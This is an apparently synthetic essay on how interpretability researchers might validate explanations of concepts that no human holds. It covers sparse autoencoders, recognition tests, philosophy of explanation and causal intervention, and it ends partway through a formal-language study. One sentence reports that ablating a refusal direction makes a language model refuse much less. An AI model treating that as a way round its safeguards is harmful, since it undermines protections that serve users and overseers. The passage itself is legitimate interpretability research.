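# How to validate an explanation of a concept that no human holds

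## What it means for a model to use a concept that no human holds

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. People write the training procedure but not what the network learns, so researchers have to look for that afterwards, and they mostly look for concepts. A concept here is a distinction that a mind or a model draws among cases and then uses. Someone who tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and eats accordingly has a concept, and so does a language model that handles French differently from English. The definition doesn't require any human to share the distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and adds that concepts "need not admit a natural human description". It also reports that most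 research has dealt with concepts people readily understand, and that the rest remain underexplored.

Explanations of concepts that no human holds are harder to check. When a researcher says that some part of a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge, a sceptic can read the texts that activate that part and see whether they mention the bridge. If a network sorts its inputs by a distinction that no human makes, the sceptic has no familiar concept to look for in the texts and needs some other kind of evidence.

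### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers for a given input, called the layer's activation, and later layers compute with that list. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word). A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, which is why researchers often describe activations in geometric terms.

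A single unit often responds to several concepts with no visible connection, so each number in the list usually doesn't stand for one thing. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network encodes far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space and letting the directions overlap a little. To measure how far an activation *h* points along a direction φ, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. To strengthen whatever φ encodes, one adds a multiple of φ to *h*. A feature is a pattern in activations, often a direction of this kind, that someone proposes as the network's encoding of a concept. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that not every representation is a direction.

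To find candidate features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …

Each *w* is a direction, each *f* is the strength (zero or more) of that direction, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

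A sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of features. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was number 31,164,353, and it had no label until somebody looked at the texts on which it fired.

### The recognition test

Getting from the number to a name follows a fairly standard routine. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a typical version:

1. Run the network over a large body of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token. Here the text is 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens, with the strengths rescaled to run from 0 to 10.
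2. Take the 20 fragments that excite the feature most, show five of them to a judge and ask what they have in common. The judge can be a person, but at this scale it is nearly always a language model, in this case GPT-4.
3. Give the resulting description to a second judge, without the recorded strengths, and ask for a prediction of how strongly the feature fires on each token of ten other fragments, five of them highly exciting and five random.
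4. Correlate the predictions with the recorded strengths. The correlation is the feature's score.

Newer versions are stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used one set of articles to write descriptions and another to test them, and had two language models grade each other's work. It also included harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. These matter because a description like "bridges" might do well against random text but badly against text about other San Francisco landmarks.

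This is a reasonable way to test a name, but the second step needs a judge who can spot the pattern, and the third needs a judge who can sort new cases by it. If neither judge can draw the distinction, the routine returns a low score. The score may also be low because the feature is noise, or because the pattern is ordinary and the labeller missed it. Because of this last possibility, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, treats the interpretability of a feature and the quality of its description as separate problems.

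Testing a concept without requiring a name for it solves only part of the problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, show a judge four text fragments on which a feature fires and one on which it does not, and ask which is the intruder. Across 56 features, people picked correctly 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Nobody has to describe the feature, so a concept that merely lacks a word can pass. But Paulo and Belrose still take human judgement as the gold standard, and they class features at the guessing level as uninterpretable. When their language-model judge rated features somewhat lower than people did, they welcomed this as a sign that it was not picking up convoluted patterns that people cannot find. That is sensible for measuring how legible a feature is to humans, but it means that a concept no human can follow will always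 fail the test.

*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, compares learned features with more than 9,000 annotated biological concepts. In one of the model's dictionaries, 13.7% of the live features earned a label, against 1.1% in an untrained dictionary, so training clearly accounts for some of the matches. The remaining 86% could be noise, biology that the database does not annotate, or distinctions that biologists do not make, and the labelling rate cannot separate these possibilities.

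*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar puzzle in a language model. Descriptions of certain features were detailed when all the examples came from one context, but vague ("a specific concept or phenomenon") when the examples came from several. The paper acknowledges that an abstract feature that people cannot interpret is hard to rule out. It leans toward a simpler explanation, that the features may tie a passage to its current subject, because strengthening them tended to make the model bring up the particular concepts under discussion.

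The opposite error, giving a familiar name to something that only resembles the familiar concept, is at least as worrying. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recall the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that researchers named because its activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of film reviews. They prefer to write *sentiment* with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the unit probably differs systematically from human sentiment. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, add that automatic labels depend only on when a feature fires, not on what it does to the output. They adopt a criterion from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role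 in the prediction. That is a better standard than a label alone, but to apply it, a researcher must first collect instances of the concept, and so must already have the concept or some substitute for it.

All this biases the published record toward human concepts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines concepts as human-understandable, while noting that hand-labelled datasets exclude any concept that is not obvious to a human observer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to Fermi's question about extraterrestrial life. Networks have a vast space of possible representations, yet researchers keep reporting familiar ones, using methods that were mostly built to detect them. The many human concepts found inside models are therefore poor evidence that models hold no others, though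 they are good evidence that models hold those concepts.

### Three ways of lacking a concept

"No human holds this concept" can mean things of very different seriousness.

In the mildest case, a language has no word for the concept. Hewitt and colleagues give the examples of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and companionable cosiness, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that only grows over time. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one. English speakers can still tell the two blues apart, and Pierucci and colleagues conclude that having a word for something is separate from having a representation of it. A longer description or a few examples makes up for the missing word.

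A more serious case is a concept that people could learn but haven't yet. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo startled top players with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflected a general pattern that nobody has yet worked out. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's notion of *proximity*, the zone between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with help. Proximity depends on the learner. When researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, they took them to grandmasters rather than beginners.

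The most serious possibility is that no human could acquire the concept, however good the teaching. Hewitt and colleagues come closest to describing this when they discuss adversarial inputs, where changing one meaningless word drastically alters a model's response and nobody can reason about why. The example is hard to interpret because the sensitivity might reflect a distinction humans can't grasp, or it might be a defect that involves no concept at all.

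Hewitt and colleagues mainly argue from the second kind of lack. They say people and machines categorize the world differently, so people need new words for machine concepts, much as chess players needed "fork" and "pin". They consider the objection that a long description in existing words could stand in for a new one. They concede that such a description may well exist for any concept, but say it would be cumbersome and would not combine with other words as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". If they are right, existing vocabulary is impractical for this purpose, which is a weaker conclusion than that it is inadequate in principle.

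They also argue that the gap will not close by itself as models improve, because superhuman systems will widen it. This seems too quick, since a machine can outplay every human by applying familiar ideas faster and further. Pierucci and colleagues rightly distinguish superior capability from unavailable concepts.

Strangeness also doesn't reliably show that a concept is foreign to humans. Nobody has met a mermaid or a centaur, but both are easy to understand because they combine parts that people already know. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that makes distant words in a text more likely to share a certain letter. This would be a bizarre thing for a model to encode, but one sentence describes it completely. Their candidate for a foreign concept is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late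 branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose most striking object turns out to be background. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases. The concept would be foreign if the model grouped them by a more exact relation, for which that phrase is the nearest human approximation.

The boundary is blurry. A combination of familiar parts can be so long that nobody could hold it in mind, which would make it foreign to people even though they could in principle describe it.

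### Identification without interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues use the term *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. Their most useful contribution is to separate two tasks that researchers usually do together. Identification means being able to locate an internal structure, measure when it is active and change it with repeatable effects. Interpretation means saying what distinction the structure encodes. Identification can succeed without interpretation. A team might know which proofs, musical passages and conversations activate a structure, which other structures lie near it, and how the model's word choice shifts when they suppress it, and still not know what it represents.

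Hewitt and colleagues built a small working instance by adding a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and training only the numbers that encode that word. The training examples contrasted answers that Gemma had scored high with answers it had scored low, so the word came to mean a good response by Gemma's scoring. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it then scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The researchers could use the word before they had any definition of it, which illustrates that using a concept and defining it are separate jobs. But the gap in scores is modest, and a good answer is a familiar idea, so the experiment does not reach the hard case of a concept that no human holds.

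Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for real candidates among structures that researchers can find again across contexts, that change the computation when someone intervenes on them, and for which the available labelling methods give weak or shifting accounts. The last condition is the weakest, because today's methods failing to find a stable name is only slight evidence that no name exists. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. Their definition also leaves open whether humans merely lack the concept at present or could never acquire it.

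It is an open empirical question whether trained models contain xeno-representations in the strong sense, meaning ones that no human could learn. *Xeno-Interpretability* gives a catalogue of examples but says they are hypothetical. It also offers a counting argument that finite descriptions cannot cover every possible distinction among a network's states, but this does not show that a model uses the distinctions left out. Because language models learn mostly from human writing, we should expect their concepts to overlap largely with human ones. Nobody has measured how many, if any, fall outside that overlap.

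### Four claims that a validation might support

"The explanation is valid" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

1. *The structure is real.* It belongs to the network and is no artefact of the tool that found it. Barez and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder may come up with features that do not exist in the original model. One check they recommend is to retrain the tool from different random starting points and see whether the same features return.
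2. *The model uses it.* Here the evidence comes from changing the structure and watching the output. Barez and colleagues measure, for instance, what share of the model's performance on a task disappears when they overwrite the structure with reference values, and whether unrelated tasks suffer as well.
3. *It tracks such and such.* The structure is active when some specified condition holds and quiet otherwise. The condition need not be a word. It could be a formula, or a procedure that sorts new cases.
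4. *The description given of it is true.* The sentence that people read, such as "this feature detects deception", correctly says what the structure encodes.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages in which autoencoder features correlated with recognisable properties of the input but had little causal effect on the computation, so the third claim held and the second largely failed. If a feature tracks suspension bridges but is labelled "San Francisco", the third claim is true and the fourth is false. A description can also be useful without being true. Barez and colleagues propose scoring explanations partly by how much they improve people's predictions of a model's behaviour, but they also complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over those that are faithful to the mechanism.

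The recognition test bears only on the third and fourth claims, and it tests the third through the fourth. A judge first has to produce a description, and the test then measures how well that description tracks the feature. This method cannot work for a concept that no human holds, because no judge can supply the description. The first two claims do not depend on it, and the third may not either, if researchers can specify the condition without recognising it.

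## The view that an explanation must be one some human can grasp

Researchers can show that a structure in a network is real, and that the network uses it, without recognising what it encodes. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a valid explanation must be one that somebody can follow. Many think it must, because people explain things to somebody, and a correct account that nobody can follow has not explained anything. Their opponents hold that an explanation is a fact about what produces what, which is true whether or not anybody grasps it, so an explanation only has to be correct to be valid. The dispute is older than neural networks, but it bears on whether it is coherent to look for a valid explanation of a concept no human holds.

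### Explanation as what gives understanding

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and held that what counts as an answer depends largely on the context in which someone asks. A doctor who asks why a patient caught pneumonia may want to know why this patient caught it and her sister didn't, or why the patient caught pneumonia and not a cold. A good answer to one question can be useless for the other.

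A related idea is that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites the philosopher Michael Strevens for this claim. Accuracy and grasp are separate requirements, and a person can meet one without the other.

Henk de Regt has done the most to explain what grasping means. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, he calls a theory intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. According to a review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists find a theory intelligible in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences. For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can see, without an exact calculation, that heating a sealed container will raise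 the pressure. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that the theories scientists find intelligible can change over time. Christiaan Huygens found gravitational attraction across empty space absurd, but later physicists used it without objection.

This view leaves room for unfamiliar concepts, because intelligibility in de Regt's sense depends on skills that people can acquire. A concept does not fail merely because nobody recognises it today. But the account is less helpful for validation. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that the crucial condition for understanding is the theory's intelligibility, not its truth, and he allows scientists to reach understanding through idealised or even fictional models. That may well be right about science, but it also means that researchers could find an account of a network intelligible,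 and use it skilfully, even when it misdescribes the network.

The best argument for requiring some kind of grasp is that every network already has a complete and correct explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *straightforward explanation*. It records every arithmetic step from a particular input to the output, and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. If explanations only had to be correct, interpretability researchers would have nothing left to do.

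### Explanation as a fact about what produces what

Wesley Salmon's 1989 history *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* traces the names of the two camps to his colleague Alberto Coffa. Coffa called Carl Hempel's theory *epistemic* because Hempel thought an explanation shows that an event was to be expected. He called his own theory and Salmon's *ontic*, meaning that they concern what exists. Suppose an atom had one chance in a hundred of decaying within the hour, and it decays. Nobody should have expected this, but on the ontic view the low probability still belongs in the explanation, because what matters is getting the objective probabilities right.

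Coffa held a stronger view than this example requires. In a passage that Oleksowicz quotes, Salmon reports Coffa's view that whatever brought an event about explains it, and that the sentences people call explanations only describe that explanation. On this view, explanations of nonhuman facts "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) takes a similar position. He is interested in how people, given their limits, build and communicate explanations, but he treats these questions as coming after the question of what counts as an explanation for what.

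Hempel fits awkwardly into this division. He took explanations to be arguments, which makes them human products, but he did not think their worth depended on anyone's reaction. He compared them to mathematical proofs, which may convince one reader and baffle another without this affecting their validity. J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), gave a psychological reason for separating an explanation's worth from people's reactions to it. He argued that the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right, because hindsight bias and overconfidence also produce that feeling. De Regt can accept this, since he defines intelligibility by what scientists can do with a theory, not by how it feels to them. Trout's warning applies more strongly to the recognition test, where a fluent label for a feature can easily produce the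 feeling of having understood it.

If the ontic view is right, a foreign concept raises no difficulty of principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of *explanatory faithfulness* shows what a standard with no listener in it looks like. An explanation *E* is faithful to a model *M*, over some distribution of data *D*, to the extent that the intermediate values that *E* prescribes at each layer closely match the activations of *M* on inputs from *D*. Matching the final output is not enough. They also set four conditions for a valid explanation in *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of the field that studies a network's internal workings:

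- it concerns the network itself, and not the software around it;
- it refers to real entities;
- it follows a causal chain without gaps;
- it makes testable predictions.

None of these mentions a human.

A trace of every arithmetic step meets the faithfulness standard perfectly, so someone who holds the ontic view must explain what is wrong with it. They can reasonably answer that most of the steps make little difference to the output, and that which steps do make a difference is an objective matter. A shorter account that kept only those steps would then be better for reasons that have nothing to do with readers. This leaves open how much of a difference counts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone must also choose the metric for precision. A team that wants a safety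 guarantee needs a more detailed account than a team that wants to slightly change the model's tone. So human purposes matter even on the ontic view, but only for settling how detailed the account should be, and whether it is correct at that level of detail still does not depend on who can follow it.

### Davidson on schemes that nobody could translate

A more radical objection is that nobody could ever be in a position to say they had found a wholly foreign set of concepts. It comes from *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974). Davidson was writing about people, and he argued against the idea that different cultures, or different periods of science, might organise experience by systems of categories so different that beliefs in one have no counterparts in the other.

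Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another. A completely different scheme would then be a language that we could not translate at all. But to treat a creature as speaking, we have to credit it with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and he doubts that we can do this without translating its words. An intermediary would not help. If a Saturnian, whose language we can translate, told us she was translating Plutonian, which we can't, we would have to wonder whether we had understood her word for "translating".

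Davidson considers two other ways we might recognise a scheme, both based on its relation to the world. The scheme might *organise* reality or experience. But one can only organise something that has parts. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it makes no sense to organise the closet itself and not the things in it. So an alien scheme would have to pick out many of the same objects as ours, and would not be so alien. Or the scheme might *fit* the evidence. Davidson argues that fitting all the possible evidence means no more than being true, so an alien scheme would be one that is "largely true but not translatable".

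Davidson then denies that we understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence, a statement such as "*Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the sentence named on the left. Davidson thinks that without a translation, we cannot understand what it would mean for the sentences of the alien language to be true.

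This argument has gaps. People can learn a language without translating it, as children do with their first. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to give counterexamples to the step from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative conceptual schemes", and identifies an equivocation in that step.

Even if Davidson's argument works, it is a weak objection to a concept that researchers can locate and manipulate but not translate. They can identify a structure in a network without translating it, so they do not first have to treat the network as a speaker. Davidson might refuse to call the structure a concept, since he ties concepts to language and even a thermostat sorts its inputs, but that would be partly a disagreement about the word. More importantly, he explicitly allows that one language may contain simple predicates that pick out things no predicate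 in another language picks out. He writes that we can make sense of this if the two languages share their objects and most of the translation succeeds. A foreign feature in a language model is much like such a predicate, because people can read the texts it sorts and can name many of the model's other features.

Davidson's argument gives us reason to doubt that all of a model's concepts are foreign to us. He also says that we can state differences more clearly when we share more background, so a claim to have found one untranslatable feature should be more credible if researchers have already explained the neighbouring features in that model.

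Davidson raises a further problem that is harder to resolve. If a companion with good eyesight points at a ketch and says "yawl" (both are two-masted sailing boats), he may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word differently. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to beliefs rather than concepts. The same problem arises if a feature fires on bridges and also on a few piers. The model may have the concept of a bridge and make mistakes, or it may have another concept, for which people have no word, and apply it correctly. Researchers have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacked, because they can see what the model does next. If it infers that cars can drive across the pier to the far shore, "mistake" is the better description.

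This only works because people know what bridges are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent it. The last condition is difficult to apply to an untranslated concept because nobody can independently tell which cases the model has got wrong.

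### Nagel on truths that nobody could conceive

Thomas Nagel thought that Davidson's position made reality depend on human minds. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he attacked the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, interprets "we" as people whose mental powers are not dramatically above or below Nagel's own, and "possibly" as leaving room for learning. A person who has never seen snow, for example, may be unable to conceive of it now but can come to do so.

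Nagel replies that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old cannot grasp some truths that other adults grasp, and that there could likewise be beings who grasp truths that we never could. We can state this possibility using very general ideas, such as *something* and *true*, even though we can say nothing more specific about those truths.

Edward is not persuaded, because Nagel explains why the view is intuitive but doesn't answer Davidson's reason for giving it up, which is the appeal to Tarski. This objection seems fair, but Nagel's possibility is still very plausible, and Edward gives a better argument for it.

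In Edward's example, a chess player resigns, and a watching child asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate on the board. The child knows the rules and has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate. He still can't follow it, and tests suggest that he will never follow such explanations except in simple positions. So someone's language can express a truth that the person can't grasp. Davidson could accept that we will never understand some truths, while insisting that each of them can be translated into our language.

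Successfully translating a network's feature into familiar parts would not show that a human can grasp it, since the combination of parts might be too long to hold in mind.

### What must be grasped, and by whom

"Some human must grasp it" is ambiguous, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from that.

On the most demanding reading, a person must grasp the concept itself well enough to sort new cases by it. The recognition test relies on this reading. A weaker reading requires only that a person grasp an explanation in which the concept appears, perhaps identified by a number. For example, a biologist might know that a protein model tends to predict a certain fold when structure 4,112 is active, that two other structures activate it, and that suppressing it shifts the model's predictions towards a looser fold. She could then say roughly what would happen if she suppressed one of those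 two, without running the model. Her understanding arguably passes de Regt's test, since she recognises characteristic consequences, even though she has no idea what structure 4,112 encodes. The weaker reading is probably the most useful here, because it keeps the link between explanation and human understanding without requiring anyone to hold the concept.

On the weakest reading, a person need only grasp the evidence that the explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss an extreme case, the zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. They do not count this as explanation. If an AI system recommends a stock, the system's past success is some reason to buy, but they would want reasons that concern the business, especially if the system might be trying to mislead. With a notebook and enough patience,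 Edward's child could check every reply to every move and confirm that checkmate follows. He would then have excellent evidence about the position itself, not just about the players' reputation, but he would still lack the overview that the players have. Mathematicians face the same situation with proofs too long for anyone to survey.

The requirement also depends on who must grasp the explanation. If it must be someone alive now, an explanation's validity changes with what schools teach. If it can be some human after suitable training, the standard is more stable, but it is hard to show that a concept fails it. Evidence from human learners can show only that a concept passes, since better teaching might always succeed where earlier teaching failed. If any reasoner will do, the requirement may exclude nothing, because the network under study already draws the concept's distinction and uses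 it, and so qualifies on a broad view of reasoners. To exclude anything, the requirement would have to specify a different reasoner and what that reasoner must be able to do.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the future of their field depends on the middle option, that people could come to understand a model's concepts with the right help. They write *C*_M for the set of concepts that the machine understands and *C*_H for the set that its human interpreter understands. Some concepts in *C*_M but not in *C*_H may matter to the model's computation yet be impossible for humans to understand, whatever the effort, translation or explanation. They call these *alien concepts*, which correspond to xeno-representations in the strong sense.

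The *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. A suitable intelligence is one with implicit explanatory knowledge "within some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define. They acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the conjecture, but they consider the weak form essential because, if it is false, they expect interpretability to meet obstacles that it cannot overcome.

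The conjecture requires only the universality of *learnable* concepts, meaning that people could acquire a machine's concept even if they do not already have it. It does not require people and machines to end up with the same concepts, which some researchers expect as models grow and which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the universality of *learned* concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main motivation is an analogy, due to the physicist David Deutsch, with universal computation. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because this kind of universality guarantees that people can execute a computation, but the dispute is over whether they can understand it. A person with unlimited paper could simulate a neural network by hand, one multiplication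 at a time, but the result would be the trace that Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves dismiss as unilluminating.

They do rule out the trace by adding a condition that the explanation should be relatively short, and they suggest a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters. How strict this is depends on the growth rate. For a model with a trillion parameters, an explanation whose length in bits is the square root of that number would take up about 125 kilobytes, the size of a short book. If the length grew as the 0.9 power, also slower than the number of parameters, it would take up nearly eight gigabytes, or several thousand books. The condition therefore permits explanations that no person could read in a lifetime, so optimism could be true even if the explanations were of no use to anyone.

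The conjecture is also in some tension with their definition of validity. If alien concepts exist, an explanation that mentions one could still refer to real entities, follow the causal chain and make testable predictions. It would then be valid by their four conditions even though people could not understand it. The hope that interpretability brings understanding would fail, but researchers could still find correct explanations, some of which might be good enough to predict or control a model.

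### Interpretability relative to a stated user

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability for a target entity rather than in general. The entity may be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI system. The paper develops its theory in detail for a *bounded formal user*. This user is formal because it has a fixed vocabulary and a way of assigning meaning to each symbol, and bounded because it has limited time or computing power.

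A model is interpretable to a user if it meets three requirements. Each concept in their shared vocabulary must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, so that a change that makes an object rounder to the user also raises the model's score for "round". The model's output must depend only on these concepts. The model must also combine them in ways the user can handle, which for humans excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

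This explicit definition settles the case of a foreign concept. A model whose output depends on a concept outside the user's vocabulary violates the second premise, so it is not interpretable for that user, though it might be interpretable for an AI system with a larger vocabulary. The definition therefore describes how well a model suits its audience, and was not designed to distinguish a true explanation of a foreign concept from a false one.

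One experiment by Barbiero and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a fixed vocabulary worsens prediction. They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 automatically extracted concepts. A model that had to make every prediction through those concepts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a channel for information outside the concepts closed most of the gap. Because the 623 concepts leave out many ordinary ones, the gap shouldn't be read as a measurement of alien concepts.

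An explanation can contain too many concepts for a person to grasp even when each one is familiar. The same researchers studied Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 human-supervised concepts, and found that about 500 of them accounted for nearly all of the dependence they measured. They judged that 500 was still too many for a person to inspect or steer directly. When they cut the number to 16, the model's predictions got worse.

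### What each side concedes

Those who tie explanation to understanding can still accept that an explanation no human can grasp is an explanation, and that it is true. For De Regt, intelligibility belongs to the theory on which an explanation rests. An explanation that rests on an unintelligible theory can exist, but it does not give understanding. Davidson argues that we cannot make sense of conceptual schemes radically different from ours, but he says it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share one scheme. His argument therefore does not support the claim that every concept in a model must be a human one.

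On the other side, Nagel cannot give an example of the truths he means, since we could conceive of anything he could fully describe. Craver grants that explanatory structures are often too complex to communicate directly, so people have to work with abstractions and idealisations of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, that a good explanation should help the listener comprehend, although their definition of a valid one mentions no listener. They also distinguish the properties that researchers value in an explanation from those that reliably indicate truth. Someone who accepts this distinction can stop asking whether an explanation feels illuminating, but must then say which properties indicate truth, in a way that people can apply to a concept they do not have.

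## The view that causal intervention is enough

Causal effect is an obvious candidate for a property that indicates truth. If researchers change a structure inside a network and the network's behaviour changes in a specific, repeatable way, the structure is real and the network uses it, whatever anyone calls it. Nobody has to recognise what the structure encodes, so a concept that no human holds can pass this test as easily as a familiar one.

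### What manipulation is evidence of

The philosopher Ian Hacking made this argument about electrons, which nobody can see. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997, first published in 1982), he argued that experimental physics gives the strongest evidence that such things exist, because physicists regularly manipulate them to produce new phenomena. He described physicists spraying electrons and positrons onto a metal sphere, and concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real".

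An experimenter doesn't need to know much about a thing to manipulate it. Ruyant explains in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice* that, for a realist of Hacking's kind, a word like "electron" can refer to whatever causes the effects that scientists produce, and scientists need only "a modest number of home truths" about its causal powers. Researchers who can locate and change a structure in a network but can't say what it encodes are in much the same position.

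James Woodward's 2003 account of causation fits this argument well. It belongs to a family of theories that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008), treat causes as handles for manipulating effects. Woodward's version relies on *interventions*. An intervention is roughly a change to one thing that could affect a second only through the first. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm, so the reading doesn't cause the storm even though it predicts it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply this view to neural networks. On their account, explaining a behaviour means identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Networks are well suited to this approach because a researcher can set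 any internal value exactly and rerun the same input, which nobody can do with a brain.

Critics of Hacking point to cases where manipulation succeeds but its object is not what it seems. Engineers move "holes" through semiconductors, and holes behave like positively charged particles, but a hole is just a place where an electron is missing. Successful manipulation shows that something in the system responds, but it is weaker evidence that the experimenter has divided the system into the right parts. Establishing that the division is right is also the main difficulty for networks.

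### Ablation and steering

The simplest interventions require no hypothesis about what a structure encodes. *Ablation* overwrites the structure with a reference value, to see what the network does without it. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on a direction associated with refusing requests, where removing the direction made a language model refuse much less and adding it made the model refuse more. They write the condition for a causal effect as

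*P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + δ)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

where *Z* is the structure's value, *Y* is the behaviour that the researcher measures and δ is the size of the push. The "do" means that the researcher set the value and did not merely observe it.

This condition is too easy to meet, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model does. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose a protocol for validating a structure without naming it:

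1. Search for a candidate structure and for some outcome that it seems to affect.
2. Fix the structure, the intervention and the outcome measure before testing.
3. Intervene on fresh data, and compare each result with the same model's behaviour on the same input. An ablation needs a justified reference value, because setting a structure to zero does not necessarily remove what it represents.
4. Run controls for general disruption. These include matched random directions, checks on the size of the activations and the fluency of the text, and altered prompts.
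5. Compare how well two statistical models predict the results. *H*₀ attributes the changes to context and general disruption, and *H*₁ adds an effect specific to the structure. The ratio *P*(data | *H*₁) / *P*(data | *H*₀), called a Bayes factor, measures how strongly the data favour *H*₁.

The fresh data in step 3 are essential because a team that checks 1,000 directions against 20 outcomes tests 20,000 pairs, and about 20 of them will show a one-in-a-thousand result by chance. With enough data, even a negligible effect can produce an enormous Bayes factor, so Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to estimate the size of the effect separately.

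The outcome can be as strange as the structure. One example is the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*. Someone still has to choose the outcome, but it need not be meaningful to anyone. Pierucci and colleagues propose the protocol but do not report running it on a real candidate.

Interventions of this kind can reject features that look excellent by other standards. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small language models on artificial grammars. In one grammar, arithmetic operators come before the expressions they apply to, so a model has to track how many more expressions the sequence needs. A sparse autoencoder found a feature that fired exactly when the sequence needed one more expression. This feature would easily have passed the recognition test.

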